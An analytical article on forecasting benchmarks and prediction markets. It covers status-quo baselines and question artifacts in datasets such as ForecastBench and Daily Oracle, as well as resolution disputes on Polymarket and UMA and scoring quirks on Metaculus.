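In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* named the same five databases and said that pre-specified templates still generated the questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) counted 250 dataset questions in each round that August, half of the total. Some wordings on the 2025 list may have changed by then, and the institute planned to update the dataset questions in the autumn.

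Market questions can be nearly settled too. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%. If those prices are accurate, even perfect foresight would improve on their Brier score by less than 0.05 per question on average.

### When the status quo breaks

An average over all questions hides how a forecaster did on the few where something changed. For the 100 questions above, the Brier scores on the two kinds of outcome are:

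| Forecaster | 10 questions with a change | 90 without | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0% | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.100 |
| Always says 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Sorts the questions | 0.478 | 0.022 | 0.068 |
| Always says 90% | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.730 |

The sorter scores much better than the flat forecaster on questions where the status quo broke, and slightly worse on the rest. The two columns have to be read together, because someone who predicts change every time gets the best score on the questions where change happened. A tester who looked only at those questions would reward false alarms.

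Huang and colleagues used household survey data to compare 13 language models with a no-change forecast, which repeated each household's last answer. They gave the models a household's history, its demographics and the state of the economy, and asked them to predict its next survey answers, such as its spending or its members' employment status. Most of the models beat the no-change forecast on numerical and categorical questions. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, made errors 12.2% smaller than the no-change forecast's on numerical questions.

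No model beat the no-change forecast when households were asked for probabilities, such as the chance of losing a job. On four of these tasks, 26.9% of the answers exactly repeated the household's previous answer. Huang and colleagues scored changed and unchanged answers separately. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 beat the no-change forecast on the changed answers, but their worse performance on the unchanged ones more than offset this gain. These models underestimated how much people stick to their previous answers.

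The models sometimes estimate persistence accurately. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) repeated an experiment, first run on people, in which the forecaster sees a series of numbers and predicts the next ones. The experimenters know the series' persistence, meaning how strongly each number depends on the one before, and can compare it with the persistence implied by the forecasts. For large, advanced models, the two values were close when the forecast was one step ahead. The models may therefore estimate persistence well in a bare series of numbers but misjudge it in a description of a household.

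Huang and colleagues also tested predictions of what happens after a shock, such as a tax rebate or the loss of a job, where the no-change forecast assumes no response. The best model, Fable 5.1, had errors on numerical questions that were 13.6% smaller than that forecast's, compared with 10.5% smaller on the ordinary tasks, so it was doing more than repeating the last answer. This may not hold for questions about elections or wars, which offer far fewer earlier cases to learn from than surveys that ask households the same questions again and again.

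### Does extrapolation count as judgment?

Good Judgment thinks much of ForecastBench doesn't test judgment. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, it argues that questions built on long data series favour AI systems, which have plenty of history and clear base rates to work with. It quotes a superforecaster who says judgment lies in knowing when number-crunching won't be enough. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this view.

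But the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark and has less to gain, also regards market questions as in some ways the better test of human-like skill, because dataset questions reward looking up data and establishing base rates. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey by the institute in which superforecasters objected that many questions about weather, sport and finance reward access to data more than judgment. In May 2026, AI systems caught up with the superforecasters' 2024 results on dataset questions, but not yet on market questions.

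Predicting the status quo can also be sound judgment, even though the answer is usually dull. Records do last for years, and a forecaster who ignored this to look more thoughtful would forecast worse. Estimating a rate of change takes some judgment, because the forecaster has to decide which earlier cases are comparable and whether the rate has shifted, as it did for the supersuit records.

Predicting the status quo is a shortcut when a forecaster has learned that ForecastBench's questions about vaccines and tenfold rises resolve to "no" and answers "no" without considering why.

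If a question asks whether protests will rise by 10% instead of tenfold, a forecaster who has looked at how protest counts vary will give a higher probability, but one who has memorised a template for predicting the status quo will not.

Good Judgment's examples pass a rough version of this test. The superforecasters who kept their forecast steady after the bank collapse in 2023 also gave a 100% chance to a Fed rate cut in September 2025, when market odds were in the low 90s, and the cut came. Always expecting the Fed to carry on as before could have produced the first forecast, but it would not have predicted when the Fed was about to change rates.

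ForecastBench includes a test of this kind because its dataset repeats the same question at up to eight deadlines. If something changes at roughly 2% a month, a forecaster who predicts "no change" out of habit will do well at 7 days and badly at 10 years. The scores can't show this yet because the superforecasters' round was in July 2024, and its three-year questions don't come due until July 2027.

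## How does the way questions are written or selected give away their answers?

A question artifact is a feature of a question's wording or selection that correlates with its answer. Someone who has learned to spot it can predict the answer without knowing anything about the event.

The idea comes from research on language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers built large test sets by showing people a sentence and paying them to write three more, one of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the written sentences alone, without the originals. It was right about 67% of the time on the best-known set, compared with about a third for guessing. One reason was that people often wrote contradictions by adding words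 such as "nobody" or "never".

People and models that write forecasting questions have habits too, and in a backtest they may also know the answers.

### Questions written backwards from the news

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) built a benchmark called Daily Oracle from news articles. They picked six articles for each day from January 2020 to December 2024. A language model summarised each article, picked out one new event and turned it into future-tense questions that someone could have asked before the article came out. This produced 16,783 yes/no questions and 14,727 with four options.

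One forecasting question is whether someone in Detroit will discover a body in a trash can on the 20400 block of Omira Street in early November 2024. The answer is yes. Nobody would have asked this in October, so the only plausible reason for the question is that it happened.

Suppose the chance of such a discovery on that block was one in a million, and someone writing questions afterwards had a 1 in 10 chance of asking about it if it happened and a 1 in 100 million chance if it didn't. The question is then ten million times as likely to be written if the discovery happened, which raises the odds of the discovery from one in a million to 10 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 91%.

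Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they call this judgment subjective. One such question is whether a recall of apple juice will grow to 133,500 cases. The instructions to the question-writing model encouraged such questions. They include an example question, based on an article about a find at Pompeii, about whether children's sketches of violent scenes will be discovered there by May 2024.

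A question set like this penalises sound reasoning. If half of these very specific questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who sensibly gives each of them 1% gets a Brier score of 0.49, almost twice as bad as the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time.

Dai and colleagues tried to balance the answers by telling the model to write one question with the answer "yes" and one with "no" for each article. But an article mostly reports what happened, so the model has to make up the "no" question by changing what the article says. One question asks whether the key prosecution witness in the New York hush money trial will be "someone other than Michael Cohen". A person writing before the trial would more naturally have asked whether it would be Cohen. If the model often writes its "no" questions this way, a forecaster can learn that "someone other than" means "no".

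Dai and colleagues acknowledge that journalists overlook events that never occur. Journalists also neglect companies that no longer exist. Paleka and colleagues imagine a company that shuts down in early 2025. In 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have been asked about its third-quarter 2025 revenue, and the correct answer would have been zero. Someone generating questions from later news is unlikely to ask this, because journalists have stopped writing about the company. A forecaster who assumes that every company in the question set survives will therefore do better on the backtest than in real life.

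### Answers that leak through selection

Many backtests take questions from forecasting platforms and keep only those that have resolved, because the others can't be scored yet. This selection alone can give away an answer, as it did for the question about Queen Elizabeth living to 100. Paleka and colleagues also describe a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be "yes", because a "no" couldn't be known until 2040.

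When a question resolves before its deadline, the timing can give away the answer. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve "yes" at any time, but usually can't resolve "no" until the deadline. The reverse is true of a question about whether something will last until a deadline. In both cases, the early answer means that the status quo has changed, so a forecaster who always predicts the status quo gets the questions that resolve early wrong.

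Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in two published datasets. The dataset by Halawi and colleagues contains questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of its questions had resolved early, so a forecaster who knew how the dataset was put together could answer them without forecasting. In the dataset by Tao and colleagues, all the questions had resolved by August 2024, and knowing this alone makes at least 10% of them trivial.

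Even these small shares can affect a ranking. Suppose the leak improves a forecaster's average Brier score on the leaked questions from 0.20 to 0. The overall score then improves by about 0.008 if 3.8% of the questions leak and by 0.020 if 10% do. The gain is larger if the events were surprising. If the forecaster would have given what happened only a 10% chance each time, the score improves by 0.81 on each leaked question and by 0.031 or 0.081 overall. For comparison, Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.015 on the questions by Bosse and colleagues.

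A model can exploit this kind of leak without having read about the outcome. Even with a training cutoff years before the event, it could still work out the answer to the Sudan question from the date of the test. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, study the other kind of leak, in which the training data contain text about what happened.

Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible outcome could have been verified by the time of the test. In a test held in January 2024, a question about whether something would happen by the end of 2023 can be kept whatever the answer was. The Sudan question must be dropped, even though its answer is known, because "no" could not have been verified until 2036. The tester only needs to check the deadline to apply this rule.

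The rule leaves fewer questions, and those that remain have short deadlines. To avoid memorised answers, a backtest also needs questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues show that the window for such questions is narrowing, as developers release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster.

Even when the deadline has passed, "no" can be harder to verify than "yes". Bosse and colleagues found that language-model agents had trouble confirming that obscure events had not happened. One of their examples is whether the EU or Italy would formalise financing or publish a tender for the Blue-Raman East Africa extension. A published tender would leave a document to find, but a search that finds nothing may have missed it.

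A tester who drops every question that can't be settled will lose more "no" answers than "yes" answers. Suppose 20 of 100 obscure events happen and all 20 are documented, but the tester can confirm only half of the 80 that don't happen. The remaining 60 questions include 20 "yes" answers, so the yes-rate rises from 20% to 33%. Bosse and colleagues reduced this risk by having an agent judge, before anyone knew the answer, whether each question could be resolved.

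### Thresholds, answer options and phrasing

A question writer who knows the outcome may copy details of it into the question. In a question about a recall, a figure like 133,500 cases probably comes from a report of the recall, whereas someone writing in advance would more likely choose a round number. Bosse and colleagues' agents wrote their questions before the events, and asked whether US measles cases would reach 2,000 and whether border officers would seize at least 800 pounds of fentanyl in a month.

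But an oddly specific number doesn't prove that the writer knew the answer. The same agents asked whether at least 2,170 trucks of aid would be collected from Gaza's crossings in December 2025, and 2,170 is 70 trucks a day for 31 days.

Testers can avoid the problem by setting thresholds by a rule. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduces FABench, a backtest whose questions about regular data releases use thresholds computed from earlier figures. One question is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The threshold can't reveal the second-quarter figure because the rule doesn't use it. The rule doesn't guarantee equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, though, because growth could easily be 0.6% again, and a tie would count as "no".

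The wrong options in a multiple-choice question can give away the answer. One Daily Oracle question asks for the starting price range of Google's Pixel 8a phone and offers $599–$649, $199–$249, $750–$800 and $499–$559. The last is correct, and it is the only range that spans $60 instead of $50, so someone who had never heard of the phone could get the answer by picking the odd one out.

The order of the options can also give away the answer. Dai and colleagues' prompt asked a language model to supply wrong answers labelled (b), (c) and (d), which left (a) for the correct one. In their published examples the correct answer appears in all four positions, so they evidently shuffled the options. Without shuffling, a forecaster could have got every question right by choosing (a).

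It is harder to judge whether hedged phrasing gives away the answer. A writer who knows that a deal was announced but never signed might ask whether the parties will "formally" conclude it, and a forecaster could learn to associate that word with "no". But "formally" also makes the condition stricter, so a careful reader should lower their probability somewhat. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to compare questions that use the word with equally strict ones that don't.

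Some questions contain their own answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to write and select open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, from about 248,000 news articles. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the exact answer, although the researchers had prompted the models to avoid this. The researchers rewrote or removed these questions before training. Some of the questions may have been harmless, since one that names three candidates contains the winner's name without revealing who won.

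### A classifier that sees only the question

Paleka and colleagues tested how much a model can guess from the question alone. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model released in 2021, to predict the answers to forecasting questions without seeing any news articles. For the four-option questions, the model also saw the options and had to predict the letter of the correct one.

They also ruled out some simpler explanations for a high score. For yes/no questions, they used equal numbers of each answer, so always answering "no" would be right only 50% of the time. They split the data by date to avoid leaking later information, and the model was old enough that it could not have seen the test questions.

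The last column of this table converts each accuracy into a skill score, the share of the Brier error removed compared with giving every answer the same probability. The conversion assumes that the classifier gives its preferred answer a probability equal to its accuracy and splits the rest evenly among the other answers.

| Question set | Accuracy by chance | Classifier's accuracy | Brier error removed |
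|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, four options | 25% | up to 80% | up to 54% |
| Daily Oracle rebuilt with newer models, four options | 25% | 55% | 16% |
| Manifold, yes/no | 50% | 59% | 3% |
| Metaculus, yes/no | 50% | 55% | 1% |

Paleka and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about the highest figure. The appendix, which describes the experiment in detail, gives up to 80% for four-option questions, while the main text gives over 80% for yes/no questions. Either would be far above chance, but 80% is much more impressive with four options than with two.

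If the appendix is right, the classifier matched or beat much stronger models. Without access to articles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in Dai and colleagues' tests, answered between 62% and 78% of the four-option questions correctly in each year's set. It almost certainly had far more world knowledge than DeBERTa, but it hadn't been trained on thousands of earlier questions from the same source.

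Paleka and colleagues believe that the classifier only picked up easy shortcuts and did no meaningful forecasting. The accuracies alone don't prove this, because a classifier can also learn topics' real base rates from the text. If half the questions in a balanced set are on topics that resolve "yes" 59% of the time, and the other half are on topics that resolve "yes" 41% of the time, knowing the topic is enough for 59% accuracy. Differences of this size could fully explain the results for Manifold and Metaculus.

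The classifier may also have learned facts from the earlier questions. Splitting the data by date stops it from learning about the future, but it can still learn something from a March question that helps it answer a related one in June. Dai and colleagues found that the more often a word had appeared in their questions over the previous 100 days, the more likely it was to appear the next day, which means many topics carry over.

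Some of the accuracy on the four-option questions could come from general knowledge. Dai and colleagues note that the wrong options, which a language model made up, may be less likely than the true answer. Ruling out an implausible option takes some knowledge of the world but little forecasting skill.

The strongest evidence for artifacts is that the classifier's accuracy fell from 80% to 55% when Paleka and colleagues rebuilt the Daily Oracle pipeline with a newer model and better prompts. If the events in the two sets were about equally predictable, much of the original accuracy came from how the questions were written. The classifier still scored 30 points above chance on the rebuilt set, and some mix of artifacts, base rates and general knowledge must explain that margin.

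A low score wouldn't prove that a set is free of artifacts either, since a stronger model might find patterns that DeBERTa missed.

Reading questions one at a time is a poor way to find such patterns. Dai and colleagues had a language model check every question for leaked information and obvious answers, and the classifier still did well on those that passed. They also asked four people to rate 60 questions by the same criteria, but the raters agreed barely more than by chance on whether a question could have been answered before the article came out. Even a careful reader of the Pixel question would need to see many others to know whether the correct option is usually the odd one out.

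### Why the lean changes direction

Questions written from news articles that already report the outcome tend to have the answer "yes", because most articles report things that happened. Daily Oracle can't be used to measure how strong this tendency is, since its prompt required equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. But "yes" is still far more common than the events described would suggest.

Questions from forecasting platforms resolve "no" more often than "yes". *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) used ForecastBench questions that came from these platforms and were likely to be covered in the news, and only 15% resolved "yes". The dataset by Halawi and colleagues also comes from forecasting platforms. Dai and colleagues found that "yes" was the answer to 39% of its yes/no questions before quality filtering and 36% after.

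A lean toward "yes" depends most on whether the question writer already knows the outcome. Using news articles doesn't by itself cause it. Bosse and colleagues' agents also started mostly from news articles, but they asked what would happen next, and only 29% of their questions resolved "yes".

A forecaster can therefore gain by recognising where a question comes from. Suppose a benchmark mixes equal numbers of backward-written questions, of which 70% resolve "yes", and tournament questions, of which 30% do. Half of all the questions resolve "yes", so the best constant forecast is 50%, with a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds apart can answer 70% for the first and 30% for the second, and score 0.21. They should be easy to tell apart when the backward-written questions include details as specific as the 20400 block of Omira Street.

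The same habit hurts a forecaster's score when the questions come from a different source. A forecaster who learned to say 70% from the backward-written questions would score 0.37 on a test made up only of the tournament questions, much worse than by saying 50% every time.

The models that Bosse and colleagues tested leaned too far toward "yes", with average forecasts between 37% and 42% on questions that resolved "yes" 29% of the time. The cause is unclear, because these models had not been trained on the question set. Subtracting each model's average excess from its forecasts would have improved its Brier score by between 0.006 and 0.016, without any new information about the events.

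### Recent question generators

Newer systems avoid some of these problems. Bosse and colleagues' agents finished writing their questions by early October 2025, before the outcomes were known, so they could not copy the outcomes into them. Bosse and colleagues resolved the questions in January 2026, after every deadline had passed.

Bosse and colleagues found that when a large institution had announced a plan and the question asked whether it would happen within about three months, the answer was almost always "no". They explain that such institutions, particularly governmental bodies like the EU, work slowly. A forecaster who understands this is using real knowledge and would give a higher probability if the deadline were three years away, whereas one who has only learned to answer "no" when a plan has been announced would not.

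FABench can generate questions for past dates, so its designers had to keep later information out of them. Its agents look for upcoming events in news and calendars published before the forecast date, and a second agent checks that each question was still open on that date and reveals nothing published later. Wang and colleagues say that FABench's questions, unlike Daily Oracle's, are written without knowledge of the outcomes. But they disclose that the writers of some questions in the first release could see the outcomes.

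Wang and colleagues tested eight models on FABench's 287 questions without search tools. The best model's result corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.20, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. They take this modest result as a sign that the models had not memorised the outcomes. It also suggests that the questions don't give away much to a model seeing them for the first time. A classifier trained on earlier questions from the same generator would be a stricter test, because it could learn patterns in how the generator writes questions.

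*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selected 1,568 events from Polymarket to train and test forecasting agents. To avoid trivial questions, it removed events where the market already gave the actual outcome a probability near 100%. This filter depends on the answer. Suppose the market gives one outcome a 97% chance in each of 100 events, and that outcome occurs in 97 of them. The filter would remove those 97 events and keep the three upsets. In the remaining set, betting against outcomes that look nearly certain is therefore a good strategy. The agents don't see market prices, but they may be able to identify such outcomes from the news.

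The filter also makes the market look worse, because it removes some of the market's best forecasts. Even so, the market did better on the test events than the best of the 12 models, with a score of 0.498 against 0.546 (summed over all possible answers, lower is better). Ye and colleagues could have avoided the bias by removing every event where the market gave any outcome a near-certain probability, whether or not that outcome occurred.

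## How can resolution wording and answer formats be exploited?

A forecaster's score depends on the official ruling, which can differ from what happened. Let q be the chance that the event happens, a the chance of a "yes" ruling if it does, and c the chance of a "yes" ruling if it doesn't. The question then resolves "yes" with probability

r = qa + (1 − q)c

Suppose a ceasefire has a 30% chance. The organiser has an 80% chance of recognising a real ceasefire and a 5% chance of mistaking something less for one. Then r = 0.24 + 0.035 = 27.5%. A proper score rewards the forecaster for saying r, so someone can gain by studying the resolution criteria and the people who apply them, without learning anything about the war. (This differs from an artifact like the odd price range in the Pixel question, which gives away the answer even when everyone agrees on what the question means.)

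### Where the wording leaves room

An event can satisfy a question's literal wording but not its intent. Polymarket ran markets on whether Strategy, a company known for buying and holding bitcoin, would sell "any" by certain dates. In May 2026, Strategy sold 32 of its roughly 843,700 bitcoin, according to the digital-asset firm Galaxy (2026). That counts as a sale under the rules, but it is hardly the change of policy most people would have had in mind.

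The opposite happened in January 2026, when US special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Polymarket announced that the raid didn't qualify as an invasion, although people might ordinarily call it one. Its contract required an offensive meant to establish control over part of the country, Quartz reported. The odds of "yes" fell below 5%.

Sometimes the rules leave the key word undefined. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a market that required a "permanent" peace deal. The parties reached an interim agreement, and traders disagreed about whether it counted.

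The source that should confirm an event may also fail to do so. Two weeks into the Iran war, Donald Trump told reporters he had spoken to Xi Jinping about it, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation in March. Devor (2026) reports in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* that Polymarket found no consensus of credible reporting, and the $12 million market on whether the two would talk that month resolved "no".

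Another market depends on how a single company labels wallets. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* describes a question about whether bitcoin will move out of wallets that the firm Arkham attributes to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's unidentified creator. A transaction doesn't count if Arkham withdraws the label. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both the chance of a transfer and the chance that Arkham keeps the label afterwards. The two may be linked, because a transfer could reveal who owns the wallet.

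The deadline in that market is 11:59 p.m. on 31 December in New York, which is 4:59 a.m. on 1 January in UTC. A transfer at 3 a.m. UTC on New Year's Day would count, but a forecaster who overlooked the time zone would think it came too late.

### The Strategy market, from rules to ruling

The market on whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026 shows how far a ruling can depart from undisputed facts. By Galaxy's account of the rules, the market would resolve "yes" if Strategy sold any bitcoin by 11:59 p.m. New York time that day. The main sources were to be company information and blockchain data, with credible reporting as a backup. The rules didn't require anyone to announce the sale by the deadline.

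Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on 1 June. The price of "yes" jumped from 10 cents to about 80. One trader bought around 700,000 "yes" shares at about 76 cents each, believing the profit was guaranteed. The sale was no longer in doubt, so the trader was betting only on the ruling. The purchase made sense only if the chance of a "yes" ruling was above about 76%.

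At 1 p.m. New York time, Polymarket added a note to the market page: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Within seconds, "yes" was trading below 1 cent.

Polymarket leaves disputed rulings to UMA, a separate service whose token holders vote on them. Someone first posts a bond of about $750 and proposes an outcome, which others can challenge by posting the same amount. Here challengers disputed two successive proposals of "no", which sent the question to a vote. Holders of 98.6% of the voting power chose "no", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

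Traders who had bought "yes" argued that the company's filing dated the sale to before the deadline. Their opponents replied that nobody could have confirmed the sale by then. Galaxy concluded that Polymarket had changed the rules after people had bet, though Galaxy owned "yes" shares and so stood to gain from that conclusion. The original wording does support Galaxy's view. Organisers also routinely use information published after a deadline, such as temperatures and inflation figures.

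The same sale counted as "yes" in the markets with 30 June and 31 December deadlines, and nobody disputed those outcomes. In July, two traders sued Polymarket over the May ruling, according to the Turkish news site Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026).

A forecaster who read the filing and said 99% would have scored 0.98 on the May question, close to the worst possible Brier score. In a set of 100 questions, that one score adds about 0.01 to the average.

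### Predicting the voters

Someone who knew how UMA's voters behave would have expected "no" as soon as the note appeared. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners, so each voter wants to vote with the majority. They can all infer from a Polymarket note how the majority is likely to vote. Galaxy wrote in June 2026 that the voters had never overturned one of these notes.

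The same habit moved the market on Trump and Xi. Devor reports that "yes" rose as high as 96.5% without any fresh news of a conversation, apparently because someone with about a tenth of the votes had announced support for it. Polymarket then said the evidence was insufficient, dozens of voters switched sides, and the price collapsed.

UMA's voters also follow precedent. In 2025, traders bet $242 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. UMA had already ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records three more votes between late June and early July, each with more than 92% of the voting power against "yes". In the final stage, "yes" never traded above 20 cents, despite an uproar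 on social media. Traders who knew the earlier rulings could rely on them instead of judging for themselves whether the outfit was a suit.

But a cautious "no" isn't always safe. In March 2025, a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to Trump's minerals deal resolved "yes" although the two countries hadn't reached an agreement. Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* attributes the ruling to a large holder of UMA tokens. A forecaster would have needed to know who held the tokens and how they would vote to predict that ruling.

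Some voters have money on the outcome. Devor found that 36 of 50 randomly sampled disputed markets had voters with live bets, all of whom voted in line with their bets. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis, reported in Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, found that only about one dispute in five had a voter with a direct stake. It also found that the ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power in most disputes.

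A vote that matches a bet doesn't prove that the bet influenced the vote, since someone who believes the answer is "no" may both buy "no" and vote for it. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes hadn't changed any outcome. According to Craig of DL News, Lambur had earlier argued that voters have a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules for the sake of the system's long-term health.

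### Is reading the fine print a skill?

There is a good case that reading the resolution criteria closely is real judgment, of the kind lawyers and insurers use in their work. The written criteria define the question, and forecasters can't be compared unless they all answer the same one. Someone who noticed the word "any" in the Strategy market was right to give a higher probability than someone who imagined a sale of thousands of bitcoin.

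Galaxy disagrees, arguing that people consult a prediction market to learn what will happen, so a price that reflects how the platform will interpret its own rules doesn't help them. For example, a company deciding whether to hold bitcoin wants to know whether Strategy will sell, regardless of when the filing appears.

Changing a question's wording separates two kinds of fine-print reading. Suppose Polymarket had asked whether Strategy would sell at least 1,000 bitcoin. A forecaster who reads criteria carefully would lower the probability, using what they know about the company's finances. They would keep their advantage under the new wording because it comes from judging how likely real events are to meet the criteria.

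Learning a resolver's habits is a shortcut, however much research it takes, because the advantage depends on who resolves the question. Suppose each event has a 50% chance of happening, and the resolver recognises only 80% of those that happen and never says "yes" to one that didn't. Forecasting 40% then scores 0.01 better than forecasting 50%. If the organiser keeps the wording but switches to a resolver who recognises every event that happens, forecasting 40% scores 0.01 worse.

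Knowledge of precedent is harder to classify. A ruling on whether one outfit counts as a suit does help define "suit" for the next market, much as a court's decision helps define a legal term. But Galaxy notes that UMA's precedents are scattered through community archives and chat threads that most traders have never seen. If Polymarket wrote those precedents into the rules, everyone could use them, and insiders would lose their advantage even though the events would be no easier to predict.

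Forecasters can avoid misleading anyone by publishing q and r separately. On 1 June, that would have meant publishing about 100% for the sale and a much lower probability for the ruling.

### When models answer a different question

Language models don't reliably keep the same interpretation of a question. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* gives the example "Will MATS applications open in March?" Without news articles, a model took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications in March, and correctly answered "yes". When given news snippets, most of them about the Mid-America Trucking Show, the model decided MATS meant the show and switched to "no", although a trade show has no obvious reason to take applications.

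A model made a similar mistake on a question about whether tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. It first said "no" with 85% confidence. After reading headlines that such tariffs were likely, it switched to "yes" with 65% confidence, even though the criteria required the tariffs to be in force. These are single examples from models released by 2025, so they show that such errors occur but not how often.

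People who build forecasting bots also report that resolution criteria and edge cases cause catastrophic misses. This was one theme in the 37 answers Metaculus received when it asked entrants in its spring 2026 tournament what others should learn from them. One bot maker lost 90 points because their bot had no instruction to assume that the event had not happened yet. The tournament's winner averaged about 19 points per question, so that loss equals the winner's average gain on nearly five questions. Another bot maker said that their worst miss, almost twice as large as their second worst, came from not telling the bot that "before" a certain date refers only to the future.

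Metaculus used AI to sort the answers into themes. It expects some answers to reflect common misperceptions, since many bot makers can't test their explanations. Even so, these misses make careful reading look less like a trick, because a bot that avoids them gains points only by answering the question the organiser asked.

### Allowing for wrong resolutions

Organisers also make plain mistakes. Suppose they reverse the correct answer at random on a share e of questions. An event with probability q then resolves "yes" with probability

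q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + (1 − 2e)q

If a question has a 2% chance of being resolved incorrectly (e = 2%), an event that is certain to happen resolves "yes" only 98% of the time. Under the log score, a forecaster who said 100% on such questions would eventually receive an infinite penalty because of a clerical error. The forecast with the best expected score is e + (1 − 2e)q, where q is the probability that the event happens.

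A cruder defence is to clamp forecasts, which means raising every probability below some limit t to t and lowering every probability above 1 − t to 1 − t. To find the best t, suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The questions below t have an average probability of t/2, so they resolve "yes" at a rate of e + (1 − 2e)t/2. A proper score is best when the single forecast for that group equals this rate:

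t = e + (1 − 2e)t/2, which gives t = 2e/(1 + 2e)

At e = 2%, t is about 3.8%. Clamping there improves the average log score by only 0.0008 compared with reporting the event's true probability, and adjusting every forecast improves it by 0.0014. Under the Brier score, clamping gains 0.00002. If the organiser stopped making mistakes, clamping would worsen the log score by about 0.0008.

The gain from clamping grows when most events are nearly certain. If every event has a 0.1% chance and 2% of the answers are wrong, clamping at 3.8% improves the average log score by 0.039, about 50 times as much as before. For each event wrongly recorded as having happened, a forecaster who says 0.1% loses 6.9, while one who says 3.8% loses 3.3.

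Real resolution errors are unlikely to be random. An error rate of 2% could mean that 4 questions in 100 are so ambiguous that the ruling could equally go either way, while the other 96 always resolve correctly. A forecaster who can identify those four should forecast 50% on them and leave the other forecasts unchanged. Clamping all 100 forecasts worsens the score by 0.035 on each clear question whose event has a 0.1% chance.

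The error rate is hard to measure. Polymarket told Devor that 0.21% of its markets went to a UMA vote over 12 months. If all of those votes and no other rulings were wrong, the best limit would be 0.4%. The true rate could be higher, because people may not bother to dispute wrong rulings in small markets. A better score after clamping doesn't measure the error rate either, since clamping also helps overconfident forecasters.

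### Spikes between the whole numbers

Some exploits use the answer format and work even when the wording is clear. On a numeric question, forecasters spread probability over a range of values. If Metaculus treats the question as continuous, the log score depends on the probability density the forecaster assigned at the correct value.

One such question asked how many commercial aircraft Airbus would report delivering in a month, with a range from 0 to 150. Airbus can't deliver 61.5 aircraft, but a smooth curve still puts some probability there. Some bot makers instead put all the probability on whole numbers, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution".

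Suppose the scoring system divides the range into 200 equal intervals, each 0.75 wide, so that 151 contain a whole number and 49 contain none. A forecaster who thinks every count is equally likely and draws a flat line puts about a quarter of the probability on the empty intervals. Using spikes to move that probability onto the other intervals multiplies the probability at the right answer by 200/151, which improves the log score by 0.28. For a count that can only run from 0 to 20, the same change improves the score by 2.25.

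The spikes raise the score whichever count turns out to be right, unlike gambles that only improve the chance of finishing first. They reflect the fact that aircraft come in whole numbers, but every forecaster knows that. Bots can submit an exact distribution through software, while people have to draw it by clicking carefully on a screen.

When Metaculus found such questions, it converted them to a discrete format, which it uses when there are no more than about 200 possible outcomes. Forecasters then assign probability to each count, so nobody can waste any on values between counts. This removes the advantage, even though the number of deliveries is as uncertain as before.

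The team of top bots beat Metaculus' professional forecasters only on numeric questions that spring. The bots led by 3.5 points per question on those, but trailed by 2.5 on binary questions and 5.0 on multiple-choice ones. Spikes that Metaculus missed could have contributed to the lead, but it comes from only a few dozen questions and may be luck.

### Forecasts too bad to count

Metaculus also rejects numeric forecasts that place little or no probability inside the question's range. Without this rule, one misunderstanding could produce an extremely bad score. For example, one question asked for the average US petrol price in April 2026, which came to $4.103 a gallon. A bot that worked in cents might centre its forecast on 410, which Metaculus would reject.

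Metaculus acknowledges that bots avoid the penalty for their worst numeric forecasts when the system rejects them. Suppose a bot earns 10 points on each of 95 questions and would lose 300 on each of the other five. Its total should be −550. If the system rejects the five bad forecasts and the bot doesn't replace them, its total is 950.

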